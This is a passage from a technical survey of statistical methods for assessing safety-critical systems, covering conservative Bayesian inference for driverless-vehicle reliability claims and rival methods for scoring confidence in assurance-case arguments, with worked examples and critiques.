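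If the shuttle had failed many times, the data would largely determine the result and the two assessors would reach similar estimates. A clean record mainly rules out high failure probabilities, but the claim depends on the low ones. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that analysts often choose a prior because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy, and so add unjustified assumptions.

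### Deriving the conservative bound

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, uses only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend. It gives the worst result over all priors consistent with that part.

Let P be the unknown failure probability per trial. Before testing, the assessor has confidence t that P is at most e. The system then passes n independent trials, and the operator wants to claim that P is at most p, where p is larger than e. A system with failure probability P passes n trials with probability (1 − P)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the confidence in the claim after the test is

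G / (G + B),

where G is the average of (1 − P)ⁿ over the belief at or below p, counting belief above p as zero, and B is the same average over the belief above p. The worst prior makes G as small as possible and B as large as possible.

The share t of the belief must lie at or below e. Within that range, a system with P = e is the least likely to pass the test, so G is smallest when all of t sits at e. The remaining 1 − t lies above e. Any of it between e and p would count in favour of the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above p. There it does most damage just above p, because those systems are the most likely to pass. The result is

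confidence ≥ t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The worst-case prior therefore has only two points, one where the system just meets the earlier target and one where it just misses the claim. No sensible engineer believes these are the only possibilities, and the method does not require that belief. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the assessor's beliefs are the constraints, here t and e, while the worst-case prior is only a cautious reading of them.

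The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. Before the test, the odds in favour of the claim are at least t/(1 − t). The test multiplies them by

[(1 − e)/(1 − p)]ⁿ ≈ exp(n(p − e)).

To reach confidence c, the system needs

n ≈ ln[c(1 − t) / ((1 − c)t)] / (p − e)

trials without a failure. For the shuttle, with t at 90%, e at one in 10,000 and p at one in 1,000, 95% confidence takes about 830 demands instead of 3,000.

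This method cannot support a claim stronger than e, however long the test. The assessor has not specified how the belief at or below e is distributed, so all of it might lie at e itself.

### The driving case

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to deaths on American roads. The claim is that a driverless car is no worse than human drivers, so p is 1.09 in 100 million per mile. The developers aimed for a car 100 times safer, so e is 1.09 in 10 billion, and the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that they succeeded. Then

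ln[(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.9)] = ln 2.11 = 0.747,

and dividing by p − e, which is 1.079 × 10⁻⁸, gives about 69 million miles without a death. The standard calculation without prior evidence asks for 275 million. Other values of t give:

| Prior confidence that the target is met | Miles without a death for 95% confidence | Miles for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 629 million |
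| 50% | 273 million | 426 million |
| 70% | 194 million | 347 million |
| 80% | 144 million | 297 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 222 million |
| 95% | none | 153 million |

An assessor with weak prior confidence needs more miles than the standard calculation gives. At a prior confidence of about 50%, the two mileages are roughly equal. The comparison is slightly inexact because the 95% in the standard calculation is not the probability that the claim is true.

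The last row shows how much the result depends on the prior. At 95% prior confidence, the car needs no road test. At 90%, the 69 million miles only halve the doubt, from 10% to 5%, and the earlier evidence has to justify the initial 90%. If the prior confidence should have been 70%, the same 69 million miles give 83% confidence instead of 95%. So the method protects the assessor from unjustified detail in the prior, but not from a wrong value of t.

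The exact target matters much less. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car is ten times safer than human drivers, rather than 100 times, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to 76 million. If the target is only twice as safe, the requirement is 137 million. An assessor who has to argue for t is better off choosing ten times than 100 times, because it is far easier to defend and adds only 7 million miles.

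### What one death does

With k failures in n trials, the chance of the observed record is proportional to

Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

instead of (1 − P)ⁿ, and the worst-case prior changes. A death is now evidence against a very safe car, and the safer the car would have been, the stronger the evidence. The worst prior therefore moves the share t from e down to the lowest value that the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this limit at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a highway however good the software is.

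In the driving case, a single death raises the mileage required by Zhao and colleagues' method from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with about 435 million under the standard calculation. To support a claim that the vehicles are 20% better than human drivers after 43 deaths, their method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a prior that treats all death rates as equally likely.

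The lower limit has no effect while the record is clean, but it has a large effect after a death. Raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² cuts the required mileage from 1.6 billion to about 920 million. If the limit is zero, no mileage is ever enough, because the worst-case prior then puts all of the probability t on a perfect car, which the death rules out.

### Tests that depend on one another

The derivation treats the trials as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops this assumption. Its model adds a second unknown, the probability that a trial fails given that the previous one failed. If this is higher than the overall failure probability, failures cluster, and so do successes.

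Let d be the assessor's prior belief that outcomes cluster in this way. If the rest of the belief is in independent trials, and d is no larger than 1 − t, the worst case becomes

t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t − d)(1 − p)ⁿ + d(1 − p)].

The last term comes from a system whose outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that it either passes every trial or fails every trial. Such a system is as likely to pass many trials in a row as to pass one, so passing more trials never shrinks the term.

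In the driving case, a 1% belief in clustering raises the requirement for 95% confidence from 69 million miles to 82 million. With a 5% belief, no number of miles is enough. With the 1% belief, confidence climbs to almost 99%, but further testing then lowers it, and it drops below 95% again after about 14 billion miles without a death. By then, even a car that just meets the target would probably have had a fatal crash, so clustering has become the better explanation of the clean record.

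In Salako and Zhao's example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the system fails less often than about once in 21,000 executions. If the assessor gives clustering a prior probability of just 0.35%, this limit weakens to one in ten.

A clean test record might mean little for ordinary reasons. The test generator may never produce the difficult cases, or the program checking the results may miss failures. Another million tests from the same generator would not reveal either problem. To rule them out, the assessor needs separate evidence, for example from planting known faults and seeing whether the tests catch them.

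There are two exceptions. First, if the component may be perfect, so that e is zero, a clean record never lowers confidence, though it may not raise confidence to the required level. This applies to a simple monitor but hardly to a learned detector. Second, an early failure followed by a long run of successes can eventually leave the assessor more confident than an unbroken record would, because the mixed record shows that outcomes are not perfectly linked.

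### Reusing evidence after a change

Operators often want to use a long record from one city or software version as evidence for the next. Zhao and colleagues add a belief about the relation between the two, such as 99% confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in the old city without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles to support the same claim there. With 99% confidence it needs 19 million further miles, and with 80% confidence it needs over 170 million.

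The last figure is more than the 69 million that would be enough if the assessor started again in the new city with 90% prior confidence, because the two-city calculation applies the 90% only to the old city. For the new city, the assessor has only the 80% belief in the comparison.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also let the assessor use a direct belief about the new conditions. Their example is a car that moves from winter to summer in the same city. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The claim to be supported is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report that confidence in this claim rises from 84.4% with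 no winter evidence to 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios, and then levels off. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

The percentages look too high. With no winter evidence, the stated beliefs allow the two-point prior for summer, and the basic formula gives 82.7%. With 1,000 winter scenarios, the worst case gives 84.7%. The winter scenarios therefore raise confidence about as much as 160 more summer scenarios would, so the estimate of how many summer scenarios they can replace is of the right order even if the confidence is not.

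The gain levels off because winter driving cannot reduce the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base that figure on a drop in adverse scenarios from 14% in winter to 9% in summer, but going from those shares to 90% confidence is a judgement, since summer might have less rain but more children on the street.

### Records that hide the type of failure

A safety monitor can fail by missing a danger or by braking needlessly, but many logs record only that a failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad showed in their 2026 study of data fidelity that the conservative method does not automatically allow for this missing detail, even though it always takes the worst prior.

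Suppose the log shows one missed danger. The assessor's beliefs may allow for a good system that almost never misses a danger and whose few failures are nearly all false alarms. The missed danger is strong evidence against that system, so the worst-case prior puts the share t on it, and confidence collapses. If the log shows only "one failure", the record fits the same system quite well, because the failure could be a false alarm. The calculation then leaves out the more damaging possibility that the failure was a missed danger.

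Not knowing the types of failures makes no difference as long as there are no failures. In their example, the monitor makes 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. If the assessor knows the type of failure, it takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. If the type is unknown, the calculation requires about a thousandth as many. If the assessor knows the type but can set a lower limit only on the total failure probability, not on the probability of each type, no amount of failure-free operation restores confidence.

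If the log contains two failures of unknown type, the assessor calculates the confidence for two missed dangers, for two false alarms and for one of each, and reports the lowest of the three values.

### Staged deployment

An operator deciding whether to put more vehicles on the road may care less about the failure rate than about the chance of getting through the next few months without a death. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety from Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to plan the growth of a fleet. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the method gives a lower limit on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period. The fleet starts small to limit the risk while little is known, and each stage completed without failure improves the prediction for the next.

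A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the car is so safe that a death in the next few million miles is very unlikely. The other 10% of belief is on some unknown higher rate x. After n clean miles, the chance of another m clean miles is about

[t + (1 − t)(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [t + (1 − t)(1 − x)ⁿ].

The worst x is an intermediate rate, because a car with a very high rate would already have had a death, and one with a very low rate would probably get through the next stage too. After a million miles without a death, the worst x for the next million is about one death in 1.4 million miles, and the chance of completing that second million without a death is at least 97.4%. This lower bound is 99.6% if the next stage is 100,000 miles and about 93% if it is ten million.

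The result depends on the ratio of new miles to old ones, so an operator who accepts a 2.6% risk per stage could double the total mileage each time. Six doublings take the fleet from one million miles to 64 million. A direct calculation gives about a 90% chance of getting there without a death. Multiplying the 97.4% chances for the six stages gives only 85%, which is too pessimistic because each stage assumes a different worst-case death rate, and the car cannot have all of these rates at once.

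The opposite mistake, using the worst-case prior for a claim about the failure rate to predict the second million miles, is more dangerous because it understates the risk. That prior puts the doubt just above p, at about one death in 92 million miles, so the risk would appear to be about 0.1% instead of 2.6%. Zhao and colleagues give similar examples of using the wrong worst-case prior.

A 2.6% chance of a death per stage is also a high risk to accept. It comes from the 10% prior doubt, and lowering it much would require either better evidence before the first stage or shorter stages.

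### Popov's criticism

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2026) objects to models that use a single accident rate for all driving. Using made-up records of 500 miles from a fleet of five cars, he compared conservative Bayesian inference with his own model, which gives each operating condition its own rate. In his 2026 keynote, Popov reports that with no accidents, the conservative method gave slightly more optimistic predictions than the multi-condition model. With two accidents, its predictions became too pessimistic, in his view, to be of practical use.

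The first result is awkward for a method whose main appeal is that it never errs on the optimistic side. It arises because a single accident rate ignores changes in the mix of miles driven under different conditions. Salako and Muhammad reply that the guarantee covers only priors within the chosen statistical model and evidence. They argue that the calculation would have been conservative if it had included the operating conditions. They support this with their proof about failure types, which has the same structure, but do not rerun Popov's example.

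I think the reply is mathematically correct, but most of the practical objection still holds. An assessor who reads "conservative" in a safety case may not realise that it means conservative assuming the accident rate is the same in all weather. Popov found the difference small in this example, but it could be larger for a fleet that moves from dry suburbs to a snowy city.

A small example reproduces the second result. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car has at most 5 accidents per 1,000 miles, considers any rate down to one per million miles possible, and wants to claim at most 10 per 1,000. After 500 miles without an accident, confidence in the claim is 99.1%. With two accidents in those 500 miles, it is about one in 75,000, even though the observed rate of 4 per 1,000 is below the claimed limit. It falls this low because the worst-case prior puts the whole 90% on a rate of one accident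 per million miles, and a car with that rate would almost never have two in 500 miles.

Defenders can answer that the assessor surely knows more than this. If there is good reason to think that no car of this type has fewer than one accident per 1,000 miles, the confidence after two accidents is 89% rather than one in 75,000. Zhao and colleagues point out that any further belief the assessor can justify makes the result less pessimistic, and Salako and Muhammad see this gradual refinement as a strength of the method. But the assessor has to adopt the extra belief before the accidents happen, because adding it afterwards in response to a disappointing answer removes the protection that the method was meant to provide.

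They can also ask where the rival model's priors come from. Popov's example with five conditions needs fifteen numbers, two for each accident rate and five for the mix of conditions, while the basic conservative bound needs only t and e. In slides that predate this criticism, Strigini (2021) said that models built from the details of a design are useful for guiding that design but less trustworthy for prediction, because they require accurate knowledge of too many things. Popov's model is simpler than those, but when there are few accidents its results depend on priors that are just as hard to defend.

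The two approaches suit different data. Popov doubts that calculations for accident-free driving are of much use when real fleets do have accidents, and this is a fair objection for minor crashes. A fleet with 180 injury crashes has enough data to estimate several rates separately, and has little need for a worst-case prior. But deaths, and failures of a simple safety monitor, may not occur at all during an assessment. The conservative bound is more useful for these events, provided that the assessor applies it separately to any condition that is likely to be much more dangerous than the rest. Each condition then needs its own prior confidence and its own record without such events. In the driving case, ten conditions with 90% prior confidence in each would require 690 million miles.

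## Scoring confidence across a whole assurance argument

Conservative Bayesian inference gives the confidence in a single claim about a failure probability. The shuttle's assurance case contains dozens of claims, and many of them, such as the claim that the proof covers the installed software, are not based on failure counts. Several methods assign a number to each piece of evidence and combine the numbers, step by step, into a score for the top-level claim.

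### From evidence to a claim

One such method is part of Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) present as a more rigorous form of assurance case. The argument is a tree. Evidence at the bottom supports simple claims, several of these subclaims together support a parent claim, and this repeats up to the top claim. A step can also have a side-claim, which states a condition for the step to be valid, for example that a list of hazards is complete.

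Suppose the shuttle's range sensor stayed within its tolerance throughout a series of test drives. The assessor first asks whether this record distinguishes a good sensor from a bad one. If e is the evidence and c the claim, one measure is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

If a good sensor would produce such a record 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, the measure is 0.5. If all the drives took place in sunshine and the likely weakness is fog, a bad sensor would do as well as a good one and the measure is zero. The record then provides no evidence about the sensor, even if the assessor is 90% confident in it for other reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rough judgements of the measure, such as low, medium or high. Once the evidence passes this check, the score for the claim is the assessor's probability that it is true, given the evidence.

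### Four methods on the same two claims

Consider a small part of the shuttle's argument. The parent claim is that the monitoring channel fails to command braking in time on at most one demand in 1,000. Two subclaims support it:

- The installed software, including the code that reads the sensor, always commands braking when the measured distance falls to the stopping distance (95% confidence).
- The range sensor overstates the distance on at most one demand in 1,000 (90% confidence).

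The parent claim is true if both subclaims are true, so the original rules of Assurance 2.0 calculate the probability that both are true. The product rule multiplies the confidences of 95% and 90% to get 85.5%, which is correct if the subclaims are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds the doubts of 5% and 10%, which leaves a confidence of at least 85% however the subclaims are related. The parent claim may be more probable than this, because it can be true even when a subclaim is false. For example, many overestimates of distance may be too small to delay braking.

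A Bayesian network can include this possibility. It represents each claim as a node and uses a conditional probability table to give the probability of the parent claim for every combination of subclaims:

| Software claim | Sensor claim | Probability that the parent claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 100% |
| True | False | 40% |
| False | True | 0% |
| False | False | 0% |

If the subclaims are independent, the score is 0.855 + 0.095 × 0.4, or 89.3%. The network can also represent a common influence on both subclaims. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developers worked carefully. Careful work makes the software claim 99% probable and the sensor claim 95% probable, while careless work makes them 59% and 45% probable. The overall confidences are still 95% and 90%, but the two claims are now more likely to be false together. The probability that both are true is 87.3%, and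 the parent's score rises to 90.4%.

Dempster-Shafer theory divides doubt into disbelief, which is the weight of evidence against a claim, and unassigned mass, which is weight that the assessor cannot place on either side. Suppose the assessor gives the software claim 93% belief, 3% disbelief and 4% unassigned mass, and the sensor claim 86%, 6% and 8%. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, belief that both claims hold is 0.93 × 0.86, or 80.0%. Disbelief is 1 − 0.97 × 0.94, or 8.8%, and the remaining 11.2% is unassigned. The result is a range from 80.0%, if all the unassigned mass counts against the combined claim, to 91.2%, if it all counts in favour. More evidence could narrow this range, whereas the 8.8% reflects evidence of an actual problem.

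Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, uses the same three quantities and calls the unassigned part uncertainty. It adds a base rate, the probability the assessor would give the claim with no evidence at all. The expected probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. With base rates of 50%, the two claims have expected probabilities of 95% and 90%, as before. When both must hold, the combined values are

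belief = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂)/3,

uncertainty = u₁u₂ + 2(b₁u₂ + u₁b₂)/3,

where b is belief, u is uncertainty, and the factors of one third and two thirds apply only to base rates of 50%. The combined base rate is 25%.

| Method | Score for the parent claim |
|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | at least 85.0% |
| Product | 85.5% |
| Bayesian network, independent subclaims | 89.3% |
| Bayesian network, common influence | 90.4% |
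| Dempster-Shafer theory | 80.0% belief, 8.8% disbelief, 11.2% unassigned |
| Subjective logic | 83.6% belief, 8.8% disbelief, 7.6% uncertainty (expected probability 85.5%) |

The evidence is the same in every row. The scores differ because the methods make different assumptions about how the subclaims are related and what happens if one is false, and because some methods report ignorance separately.

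### How the subclaims are related

The relation between subclaims can matter much more than the choice of method. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use, because scores fall as an argument grows, whatever its structure. They now choose a rule for each step. Two subclaims with 95% and 90% confidence can give very different results:

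| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The parent needs both, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 85.5% |
| They cover separate parts of the problem, with equal weight | Take the average | 92.5% |
| One covers only ground that the other already covers | Take the higher confidence | 95% |
| They support the same claim in independent ways | Multiply the doubts | 99.5% |

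In their example of independent support, engineers check the claim that a program contains no unreachable code by testing and by static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If testing leaves a 5% doubt and static analysis a 10% doubt, there is a 0.5% chance that both miss the problem.

This rule can overstate confidence. Suppose the assessor was 90% confident before seeing any evidence, testing raised this to 95%, and static analysis alone would have left it at 90%. The static analysis adds nothing, so the combined confidence should be 95%.

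The side-claim causes the opposite problem. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the two checks are independent enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. But that 95% still stands even if the checks overlap completely. Averaging the two cases, weighted 90% to 10%, gives about 99%.

The averaging rule also needs careful interpretation. In another of their examples, three claims about separate hazards have confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, and the hazards account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk. The weighted average, 90.5%, is a reasonable estimate of the share of the risk that is under control. It cannot be the probability that all three hazards are under control, which is at most 80%, the confidence in the weakest claim.

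Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian networks where subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways, and illustrate this with a network for software testing. With invented inputs, the network gives the software a 98.5% probability of being correct before any test, and passing the tests raises this only to 99.5%. The high score therefore comes mostly from the prior, but a reader couldn't tell this from the 99.5% alone. The tests add little because an incorrect program would pass them 33% of the time. This is largely due to an unreliable method of judging whether outputs are correct. Requiring a specification that engineers can test against reduces the 33% to 13%.

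### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues applied the original rules to part of a safety case for an advanced AI system. The claim was that its developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims split the seven days into one to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the system down. Each subclaim had a piece of evidence and a side-claim, and the step that joined the subclaims had its own side-claim, so the assessor had to supply seven probabilities.

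With illustrative probabilities, the product rule gave about 20% and the sum of doubts gave zero. The researchers then asked what confidence p each component would need for 95% at the top. The two rules give

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.99286,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.99270.

The arithmetic is right. Seven components have to share a total doubt of 5%, which leaves about 0.7% each. Barrett and colleagues say that both rules assume independence, but the sum-of-doubts bound holds even without that assumption.

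A complete case has many more components. Dividing the same 5% total doubt equally among 110 pieces of evidence would require about 99.95% confidence in each. Few experts could justify that figure for a claim about future events.

The newer rules do not solve the problem in this example. Each of the three subclaims assumes that the previous one succeeded, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying their probabilities is exactly right.

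Diverse evidence could help at lower levels of the argument. A component with two independent lines of support reaches 99.3% confidence if each line has about 91.5%, because the probability that both fail is the product of their individual probabilities of failure. With three lines, about 81% each is enough. The lines would have to fail for different reasons, and the confidence in each would have to rest on separate evidence. Two reports by the same team, using the same attack records, would not qualify. Diversity also cannot replace a missing stage. For example, two excellent arguments that the developer will detect an attack do not make the developer any more likely to shut the system down.

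### Counterexamples from NASA

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 scoring methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs to examples that each method's developers had published and looked for implausible results.

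Some methods gave an argument a high score despite a serious weakness, because most of its claims were strong. For example, if 19 subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, the average is 90.5%. The score could also depend on how finely somebody divided the argument. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%, with no new evidence.

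A third problem is that a safety score can stay too high even when the list of hazards is almost certainly incomplete. One Bayesian network scored a system's safety from two controlled hazards and a claim that the list of hazards was complete. Cutting the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the safety score only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would never score such arguments. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound: the subclaims and side-claim must together guarantee the parent claim, and the evidence must justify accepting each of them as true. Assessors also search for defeaters, and either resolve each one or record it as a residual doubt whose risk they have judged acceptable. A claim with 5% confidence, or a hazard list with 0.01%, would fail before anyone calculated a score. Assessors use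 the score alongside the logical check and the record of defeaters, not as a substitute for either.

This handles the extreme cases but not the moderate ones. If 19 claims have 99% confidence and one has 80%, an assessor might accept all 20 as true. The average is 98%, but if the parent claim needs all 20 and they are independent, confidence in the parent should be 66%. The logical check does not prevent an assessor from choosing the wrong rule for combining confidence.

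Bloomfield and Rushby respond to the concern about dividing the argument by arguing that if a test campaign were split into ten parts, each part would deserve less confidence than the whole. This is true of tests but may not hold for a list of hazards. A better safeguard is to weight each part by its share of the risk, so that the ten smaller claims together count for no more than the one they replaced and the average stays at 72.5%.

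Logical soundness is also hard to achieve for a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, concede that systems using machine learning may lack the structure that could give reasons to believe claims about them. They suggest placing such a component in a design that needs little or no trust in it. The shuttle's monitor reduces the need to trust the detector not to miss pedestrians, so their method suits the monitor's part of the argument better than the detector's.

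### Dempster's rule when sources conflict

Another objection to methods based on Dempster-Shafer theory concerns how they combine two sources that address the same question. Dempster's rule multiplies the sources' masses, discards every combination in which they contradict each other, and scales the rest up to total 100%.

An example by the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh, adapted here to the shuttle, shows how Dempster's rule can fail. Two investigators ask why the detector missed a pedestrian. One assigns 99% to fog and 1% to glare, and the other assigns 99% to a dirty lens and 1% to glare. They agree only on glare, with a combined mass of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The rule discards the other 99.99% and assigns 100% belief to glare, which both investigators considered very unlikely.

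The inputs are partly at fault, because each investigator completely ruled out the other's main explanation. If each instead gives 98% to the preferred cause and leaves 1% unassigned, the same rule gives 49% to fog, 49% to a dirty lens and 1.5% to glare. Another remedy is Ronald Yager's rule, which moves the conflicting mass to the unassigned part. In the original example, that leaves 99.99% unassigned, reflecting the investigators' disagreement. But there are many such rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take their number as a sign that researchers have not settled how to apply the theory.

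### No test against outcomes

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports that Graydon and Holloway also had little success reproducing the published examples. They concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) still found too few case studies and controlled experiments to show that the scores are trustworthy. The most direct test would be to follow claims that scored 95% and see how many turned out to be false. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing that at most 5% are false takes about 60 independent claims that all prove true. Each claim could take years to settle, and developers may change the system before then.

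Defenders of scoring propose a more modest use. SRI's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, slides about the software tool for Assurance 2.0, advise against basing the overall decision on the score. Assessors instead use it to find weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments for systems that need different levels of assurance. These uses require only that the scores rank correctly, but the ranking can depend on whether the evidence is assumed to be independent. Two independent lines of evidence with 80% confidence each have a combined score of 96%, which is higher than a single line at 95%. If the two lines overlap completely, their combined score is 80%, which is lower.

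### What practitioners do, and what scoring costs

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. The most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. Participants preferred these qualitative methods and were wary of numerical ones. Their concerns were extra work, poor guidance, subjective results and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so the sample may not represent the whole field, but these concerns closely match the technical objections.

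Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated the extra work. They modelled an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, similar in size to published cases, and counted the decisions an assessor would have to make. They assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence, half a minute for each setting in a reasoning step, and sensible default settings for 80% of the steps:

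| Method | Decisions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | 735 | 26 |

The timings come from intuition, so the hours are rough, but ranking the methods by number of decisions gives the same order. Judging the evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours for Certus and 11 of the 14 for the Bayesian network. The Dempster-Shafer method takes about twice as long, mainly because it requires two judgements on each piece of evidence, a decision and the confidence in it, and the model allows five minutes for each. If judging the confidence took one minute, the total would fall to about 17 hours. Five minutes also seems short for a judgement that might need a panel of experts.

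Diemert and Weber developed Certus, which took the least effort of the methods they compared. Assessors use this small programming language to describe their confidence in words. Each word stands for a fuzzy set, a range that can include some values only partly. For example, "high" fully covers 0.6 to 0.8 and partly covers 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.9. Assessors then write readable rules, such as that the parent's confidence is low if either subclaim's confidence is low. Without shortcuts for common rules, the model would require over 10,000 decisions.

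Certus's readable rules address the complaint that scoring is a black box, and describing confidence in words discourages false precision. But Certus counts 70% confidence fully as "high", although each component in Barrett and colleagues' example needed 99.3%. Its built-in rule for averaging confidence levels can also hide a weak claim, just as a numerical average does. With 19 subclaims at "very high" and one at "zero", the rule returns "high". An assessor can avoid this by using the minimum instead.

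### A common set of rules, and updates during operation

Two recent proposals use subjective logic. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give every element of an argument a belief, disbelief, uncertainty and base rate, and assign a mathematical operation to every link. They use separate operations for subclaims that must all hold, alternatives where one is enough, and several sources of evidence about one claim. Each link also has its own values for how strongly the conclusion follows if the premise is true and if it is false.

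In Herd and colleagues' worked example, every piece of evidence has 100% belief, but each link in the argument has 5% uncertainty. Belief in the top claim is 86%, because doubts about the reasoning accumulate even when the evidence is perfect. With more realistic evidence, belief in the top claim falls to 74%, with 5% disbelief and 21% uncertainty. The approach exposes assumptions that a diagram would leave implicit. But assessors have to supply more values as the argument grows, and the main operations assume that the evidence is independent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that it often isn't, for example when several measurements come from the same data set.

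*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Kelly, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the score while the system operates. Its example is a network that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator. A monitor checks groups of ten images and records a violation whenever the network misses at least half the cones within a set distance. Ten images without a violation count as new evidence with 83% belief and 17% uncertainty, which gradually strengthens the claim about the detector's performance. After a violation, the method also shifts some belief directly to disbelief. In the simulation, belief dropped quickly after violations and recovered slowly.

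This makes the score useful as an alarm, but it is not a Bayesian posterior, because the method deliberately penalises violations more than Bayes' rule would. The calculation treats successive groups of images as independent, although they may show the same cones. It also relies on the simulator for the correct positions, which a real vehicle would not have. The score also depends on the threshold for a violation. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every image would never cause a violation, so confidence in it would keep rising.

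### A degree of belief and a failure rate

A more basic problem is that the cone detector's initial score treats a success rate as if it were a degree of belief in a claim. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. Herd, Kelly, Heinemann and colleagues convert these counts into about 96% belief in the claim about its performance, before adding some uncertainty for the quality of the data. But for conditions like those in the test, these results make it almost certainly true that the network finds at least 90% of cones and almost certainly false that it finds at least 99%, so 96% is the wrong degree of belief in either claim.

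People can make the reverse mistake with the top score. Diemert and Weber warn that non-experts may read 0.93 confidence as a 0.07 probability of system failure. For the shuttle's monitoring channel, a score of 85% means a 15% probability that the claimed limit of one failure in 1,000 demands is wrong, not that the channel fails on 15% of demands.

If the top claim were only that the channel is "adequately safe", the score could not lead to a failure probability at all. A claim that contains a failure rate makes the connection possible. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

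R = P · R₁ + (1 − P) · R₂,

where P is the confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is right and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. For the monitoring channel, P is 85% and R₁ is at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The assurance argument does not supply R₂. If the assessor can justify a value of one in 50, the average failure probability is at most about one in 260. An assessor who can justify nothing has to set R₂ to 1, which gives the bound x + y − xy from the Sizewell B discussion, here about 15%.

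The choice of scoring method affects this result less than R₂ does. Using the highest score in the comparison, 90.4%, improves the average from one in 260 to about one in 350. If R₂ is one in five instead of one in 50, the average at 85% confidence worsens to about one in 32. Evidence that limits how badly the channel could perform, such as a record of failure-free demands, may therefore be more useful than a higher score.

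## Evidence that shares errors, conflicts or is missing

Many rules for combining evidence assume that errors in different pieces are independent, but one mistake often affects several pieces. Suppose the people who specified the shuttle's detector forgot about wheelchair users. The staff who label the test images follow the specification and leave wheelchair users unmarked, so the detector's failures to detect them aren't counted as errors. The simulation team uses the same list of road users, so the simulation contains no wheelchair users either. The test and simulation results then agree, but both are wrong because of the same omission.

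Shared data can have the same effect. If developers train and test a detector on images with the same labelling errors, the detector learns the errors and the test scores them as correct. If developers build both the simulator and the operational profile from summer recordings, both will contain too little fog.

### Two arguments for one claim

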